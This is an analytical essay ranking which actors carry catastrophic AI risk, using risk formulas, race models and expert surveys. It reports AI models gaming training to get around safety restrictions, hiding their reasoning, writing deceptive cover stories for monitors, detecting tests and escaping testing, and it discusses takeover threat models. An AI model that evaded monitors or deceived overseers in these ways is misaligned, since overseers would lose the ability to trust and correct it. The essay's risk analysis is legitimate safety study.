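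### Better paperwork, same practice

Several companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. xAI's second framework fits this pattern because it replaced two numbers with "acceptable" risk.

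The laws may encourage developers to write vague frameworks. New York requires a large developer to follow its own framework and prohibits materially false statements about whether it does. It is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise to use good judgement than a promise to stop at a particular test score. Regulators can also check whether a framework exists far more easily than whether engineers follow it.

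Audits only partly help, because Illinois's auditors will assess whether a company follows its framework, and a company with a weak framework could still pass. The accord has a similar gap, because each company sets its minimum standards internally. Regulators could close this gap by setting some limits themselves, such as how often a model may help with a hazardous biology task after a skilled attacker has tried to break its safeguards. Companies might then train their models to pass the chosen test, so regulators would have to keep the questions secret and change them often.

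### Moving to weaker models

Safeguards on one model can lead a determined user to switch to another, as happened on the chikungunya platform. Its operator wrote an automatic test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator described the task as fixing excessive refusals.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on how much weaker the other model is. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mostly clerical help from its weaker models. Suppose the best model gives someone a 30% chance of completing a dangerous step and the alternative gives 10%. Blocking the best model cuts that chance by two-thirds. If the alternative improves until it gives 25%, blocking cuts the chance by only a sixth. Open-weight models are about half a year behind in hacking, so this protection has to be renewed constantly.

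When a company's filters drive a user elsewhere, investigators also lose the record that company would have kept. It makes more sense for companies to warn one another, as Anthropic says it did in the chikungunya case, and to agree on a common minimum for the most dangerous requests than for one company to loosen its filters. Looser filters would keep suspicious users in view but also give them better help.

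### Actors that no channel reaches

Some people will have a capable model, no interest in safety, and no reason to fear regulators. Others can still keep them from getting what they lack, detect them, deter them, or limit the damage they do.

Denial works best before a model's parameters are public. After that, it has to focus on the physical things an attacker still needs. Someone planning a biological attack with an open-weight model still needs biological materials, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check both the order and the customer. A state with its own laboratories is much harder to stop this way.

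Anthropic argues that AI companies can detect threats that governments can't, partly because researchers disclose secrets when they ask chatbots for help. But the chikungunya platform hid its requests by using a service that keeps no data. Ordinary businesses have good reasons to want such privacy, but AI companies may have to refuse it for their most capable biology models.

Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish. Anthropic finds that you can no longer tell who was behind an attack from its sophistication. A government might therefore blame a state for a criminal's attack, or blame a criminal for a state's. Deterrence is also useless against people who, like some of Aum's leaders, welcome disaster.

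Resilience means limiting the harm from an attack or accident, whoever causes it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. If so, societies have time to strengthen their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so some defences belong outside the model, such as in the recipient's email filter.

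The argument for resilience is particularly strong for the most careless developers, because resilience doesn't depend on finding them or changing anyone's mind. Suppose that all attackers are equally dangerous, and that bans stop 90% of attacks by the half who use commercial models. Bans then prevent 45% of the expected harm. A defence that halves the damage from every attack, including attacks by people nobody knew about, prevents 50%. Better patching, backup power and disease surveillance would be useful even if no AI attack ever happened.

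Resilience is slow and expensive to build, though. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but a hospital may take months to install the fix, and new vaccine factories take years to build. Resilience may also do little against an AI system that escapes control and adapts faster than its opponents. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. If automated research does lead there, defenders could lose the time they need for resilience to work, and it would matter more to stop developers from carelessly building the most dangerous systems.

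## Which kinds carry most of the catastrophic risk

A kind of actor can account for a large share of the risk because each member is very dangerous or because it has a great many members. If actors cause catastrophes independently of one another, a single formula combines both. With nₖ actors of kind k, each having a chance pₖ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

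P = 1 − ∏ₖ (1 − pₖ)^(nₖ)

Here 1 − pₖ is the chance that one actor causes no catastrophe during the year. The symbol ∏ means multiplying these chances across every actor of every kind, which gives the chance that nobody causes one. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does.

The numbers in this table are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Kind | Number of actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe |
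|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent companies | 3 | 2% | 5.9% |
| State programmes | 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| Small laboratories | 300 | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| Criminal groups | 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

Three companies are far more likely to cause a catastrophe here than 10,000 criminal groups combined, and the four kinds together have about a 10% chance of causing at least one. But the criminals' total would pass the companies' if each group's chance rose about sixtyfold, and a hundredfold rise, to 0.001%, would bring it to 9.5%, the largest of the four.

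A rise of that size is conceivable. A figure of 0.00001% could mean that one group in a thousand attempts something disastrous in a given year and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. A model that raised the success rate to one in a hundred would produce the hundredfold increase even if no criminal became more reckless. The ranking therefore depends on how far capability spreads from the best-equipped actors to everyone else.

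### How capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that each actor also gets more performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders stay ahead. Dangerous abilities should therefore appear first at the leading companies and reach others later. An open-weight release lets others get them sooner, because they don't have to pay for training.

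How much it matters that a developer trails the leaders depends on the danger. Some catastrophes require a fixed level of ability. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, and more people get access to that ability every year. Other catastrophes require an advantage over everybody else. An AI system trying to seize control of a country would have to defeat defenders who also have AI, so a model a year behind the leaders might have little chance. Misuse of biology is closer to the first kind and loss of control is closer to the second, which is a good reason to rank the actors separately for each.

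### Suppliers and users

The formula stops working when one actor's behaviour changes the danger from others. If a company publishes a capable model with weak safeguards, anyone can get it, so the danger from thousands of criminal groups may rise at once. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that developers describe the likely attackers before such a release, because nobody can recall the model and tests are better for finding dangers than for showing that a model is safe.

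Such a catastrophe counts toward the risk from both the supplier and the user. For example, a company might have a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model this year. If it does, malicious users have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, they have a 0.5% chance. The overall risk is 0.95%. If the company were careful and didn't release the model, the risk would fall to 0.5%, a reduction of 47%. Stopping every malicious user would reduce it by 100%. The two reductions add up to 147% because many of the catastrophes need both a careless supplier and a malicious user, so stopping either one would prevent them.

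The total risk therefore can't be divided into separate shares for each kind of actor. A more useful measure is how far the risk would fall if one kind became careful and the others stayed the same.

That depends partly on what users could get elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a company deciding whether to release a model with both good and harmful uses. If the company withholds it, other people wait a random length of time for a substitute, which they might steal, copy by distillation or get from a competitor. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders 1.43 years. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so a release would have made a difference to them. Nearly all opportunists with no other source would also still be waiting.

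On this reasoning, a careless supplier bears most of the blame for an opportunist's attack but less than half for one by a well-equipped state. The exact percentages come from assumed waiting times, not measurements. Commey also finds that withholding a model can backfire if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. That alone doesn't make release the better choice, because a release might still bring in many new attackers or cause irreversible losses.

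Modifiers who remove refusals from models are easier to replace than the companies that supply the models. More than a thousand accounts have published models with refusals removed, so users would hardly notice if one modifier stopped. But if a company withheld the strongest open-weight model, users would have to use a weaker one.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning company can make a harmful release. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people who all want to do good, any one of whom can take some step alone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the step would help. A harmful step still happens if just one of them overestimates its value by enough. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be further from the truth in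 a larger group.

Their formula has the same form as the one above. If each of N people has a chance p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of their examples, the step's true value is −1 and people's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so one person working alone has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. If each of the 5 to 20 companies estimated earlier to be less than a year behind the frontier had that same chance, the chance of at least one making the mistake would be 58% with 5 companies and 97% with 20.

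Those figures apply only if the companies make unrelated errors. Companies that read the same research and run the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 16%. But companies also differ in predictable ways, and one whose leaders think biological risk is imaginary is more likely to release a dangerous model than one whose leaders worry about it. The curse therefore gives sceptical and opposed developers disproportionate influence over what becomes public.

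Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position hold a vote, defer to an existing institution, or act only if the benefits look well above zero. In one version of their model, the best threshold for acting is an estimated benefit of 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. These remedies would help with well-meaning companies that recognise the problem, but would do nothing about a company that is sure it is right or a government that cares mainly about its own advantage.

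The paper also raises the objection to its own proposal that many people who defied their peers did a lot of good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to defend acting alone. History gives this defence some support, but only for actions that people could survive and often reverse. The settler who brought rabbits to Australia in 1859 expected them to do little harm, but they destroyed large areas of farmland. Publishing a model's parameters is more like releasing rabbits than like most acts of dissent, because it can't be undone.

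### Racing

Competition can also make one actor's carelessness dangerous for everyone. In the race model mentioned earlier, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team trying to build the first very powerful AI has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, for instance, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

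Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. Armstrong and colleagues measure this as enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success seems as bad as a disaster. A team that cuts its safety a little becomes more likely to win, but it also takes more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at 1 if that figure is higher. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the highest capability a team can have. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

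| Enmity | What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everything | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everything | 42% | 67% |

The percentages come from a very simple model and aren't forecasts. More rivals and more hostility usually make the winner less careful, but extra teams can lower the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners.

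In this model, a company can raise the risk without winning. Three careful companies that each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would create a total yearly risk of 3.0%. Adding a careless competitor with a 2% chance raises the total to 4.9%. If the competitor also frightens the other three into hurrying, and their chances rise to 1.5% each, the total becomes 6.3%. Almost half of the increase from 3.0% to 6.3% then comes from the careful companies' response. This kind of response is realistic, because the leading companies have already made some of their promises to pause conditional on what competitors do.

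### The case that the leaders dominate

Careful developers may be as dangerous as careless ones. MIRI says on its If Anyone Builds It site that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless". It considers Anthropic's plans vague and poorly thought through, and argues that the company looks responsible only by comparison with other AI companies. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's central claim, that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods is human extinction. If this is right, catastrophe is likely whoever succeeds, however careful they are, and the most dangerous companies are the ones closest to succeeding.

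Even people who find that too pessimistic have reason to worry about the leaders. The Future of Life Institute says its reviewers thought the leaders had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by weakening their promises to pause. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This is relevant to the grades, but the leaders did change their promises.

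Employees at the two top-ranked companies are worried too. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Training rewards the models for high scores, which can teach them to get around safety restrictions when cheating raises their scores. The most advanced ones have also hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

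OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. It also acknowledged that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", which means a company can be dangerous before the public or any outside tester sees its model.

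Paul Christiano gave the most specific warning that month. He helped invent the method of training models on human preferences and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person would be as powerless to stop them as to stop the US military.

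A few days later, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slowed down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports his three-year estimate if the laboratories take no proactive steps.

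Christiano spoke as a private citizen, and his numbers are judgements, but they illustrate how much risk a few companies might carry. If five frontier companies contributed equally and independently to a 10% yearly risk of catastrophe, each would have about a 2.1% chance of causing one in a given year. For 10,000 criminal groups to create the same total risk, each would need a yearly chance of about 1 in 95,000.

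### Replies to that case

Some researchers think today's models are easier to control than these warnings suggest. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Harvard describes current models as having "bounded misalignment": they cheat, cut corners and misread instructions, but their failures relate to the task and don't serve a secret plan. If he is right, one model can monitor another with little risk that the two will cooperate against their developers. Barak doesn't rule out that more capable models will scheme. Mills's sources describe newer models hiding their reasoning, which weakens Barak's argument, although a model might hide cheating on a test without having any larger plan.

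A second reply is that part of the danger comes from being first, whichever company that is. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, competitors a few months behind could reach the same abilities, perhaps with less care. The risk would then fall by less than the two companies' share of it suggests. MIRI accepts that stopping one company isn't enough, which is why it wants governments to stop all of them.

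Christiano's concern about security complicates this reply. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that laboratories should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which might take six to twelve months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. A careful company with poor security can therefore end up supplying a careless one with its algorithms. It also has more trouble slowing down later, because a rival could steal its work and continue it.

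The leading developers can also reduce the danger from everyone behind them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the strongest models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Barak argues more broadly that defenders should win many contests if well-intentioned actors have much more computing power and use it wisely. This could reduce the danger from careless developers behind the leaders for as long as the leaders stay ahead.

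The defence might come too late. In Commey's model, chosen defenders get early access, but this helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need six months on average and attackers find substitutes at Commey's baseline rate, a six-month head start succeeds about 52% of the time, and a one-year head start 64%. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 68% of the time, because some attackers would find a substitute first.

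Pilz and colleagues also warn that biology may favour attackers so strongly that better models won't help defenders enough. And the plan only works if developers can control their own leading models, which the insiders doubt. The defensive argument is therefore much stronger when the risk is misuse of weaker models than when it is loss of control at the frontier.

### Ranking the kinds by type of catastrophe

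The ranks below are judgements about how much of the risk added by AI would disappear if each kind of actor became careful or, for criminals and mass-harm groups, stopped. A rank of 1 means the largest reduction in risk. Leading companies appear separately because the better ones don't belong among the careless developers.

| Kind | Loss of control | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
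| Leading companies that take some care | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Negligent companies | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| State programmes | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Opposed developers and modifiers | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Criminal actors | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Under-resourced actors | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Mass-harm groups | 7 | 1 | 5 |

**Loss of control.** The leading companies as a group carry the most risk because they have the most powerful models and use them internally before anyone else can examine them. OpenAI's models have already escaped testing and attacked Hugging Face. A negligent company at the frontier may be more dangerous than any single careful one, but there are fewer negligent ones. For example, three leading companies with a 1% chance each of causing a catastrophe would together create more risk than one negligent company with a 2% chance. This ranking could change if xAI took a clear lead.

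State programmes rank third because no government is known to have a frontier programme of its own, though one could seize a laboratory or steal its work. They would arguably rank first in a future war, when a government might accept the risks of a dangerous AI to avoid defeat. Opposed developers rank below state programmes because no head of a leading laboratory is known to welcome the replacement of humans by AI.

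Criminals who trade stolen keys and under-resourced users who leave agents exposed are more likely to help a runaway system than to create one. A group seeking mass harm might deliberately set a model loose, but it would first need a model powerful enough to evade everyone else's defences.

**Biological misuse.** Mass-harm groups rank first because they are the only actors here who want a catastrophe. Few have had the skill to cause one, so this ranking depends on models giving them real help with laboratory work. Barak thinks a lack of information may be a bigger obstacle to making biological weapons than to making other weapons of mass destruction, since many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. He sees model refusals as a way to gain time for better defences, such as vaccines and checks on DNA orders.

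Negligent companies rank next because one open-weight release could permanently arm every such group. This ranking covers only the biological risk that AI adds. States would probably rank first for biological risk overall, but their specialists need less help from a model.

Leading companies' models contain the most biological knowledge, but their filters stop many dangerous requests. The filters could fail, or someone could steal the model. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a company might release one without discovering what it can do. Opposed modifiers, criminal sellers and under-resourced developers could each give an attacker a model with weak refusals, but the attacker would usually have other ways to get one.

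**Cyber misuse.** States are best placed to prepare simultaneous attacks on a country's power, water and communications, and a war could give them a reason to carry out those attacks. Criminals come second because there are many of them and they may sell access to a state or a mass-harm group. Anthropic claims that AI has put individuals on a level with states, but this would move criminals higher only if it held for long, coordinated operations.

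Negligent companies supply hacking ability by releasing open-weight models, and leading companies could supply it if their models are stolen or hackers use stolen accounts. Mass-harm groups have the motive for a deadly attack and might buy access from a broker. Under-resourced software projects add to the number of vulnerable machines. Opposed modifiers add the least risk because hackers who want fewer refusals have many alternatives.

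Cyber misuse probably contributes less to catastrophic risk than the other two routes, since an attack would have to cut off essential services for a long time to kill millions of people. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because it makes fixing software cheaper and could give a small hospital a security team that works day and night. But he accepts that attackers may start using it before defenders do, so the next few years could be worse than the years after them.

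### What specialists expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 risks, giving detailed estimates only for those they knew well. They estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if organisations carried on as they were and if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

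| Risk | No additional precautions | Cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" covers deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and misaligned systems. The risks overlap, so they should not be added together. A 21% chance over five years equals about 4.6% a year if the risk stays constant.

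These experts did not rate either misuse or loss of control as clearly the larger risk. The small differences between the top risks mean little, because the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The experts expected precautions to reduce the risk from competition the most in relative terms, by more than half, which suggests that they thought racing was easier to reduce than malicious use.

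The survey's definition of catastrophe is much broader than several million deaths. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to institutions such as democracy. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for far deadlier events, such as 800 million deaths, by 2030. The experts answered the survey before the advances and incidents of 2026, which might have raised or lowered their estimates.

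Saeri and colleagues asked experts who was responsible for dealing with each risk, taking into account who could act, who ought to, and whose failure would let the harm happen. They did not ask which of the five kinds of actor was most dangerous. For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave developers of general-purpose models a typical rating of 4 or 5 out of 5, and they rated governments and regulators about as highly. They gave users moderate responsibility at most, even for harms that people cause on purpose. They reasoned that a developer can prevent many different harms by changing one model, whereas anyone trying to stop users has to find them one at a time.
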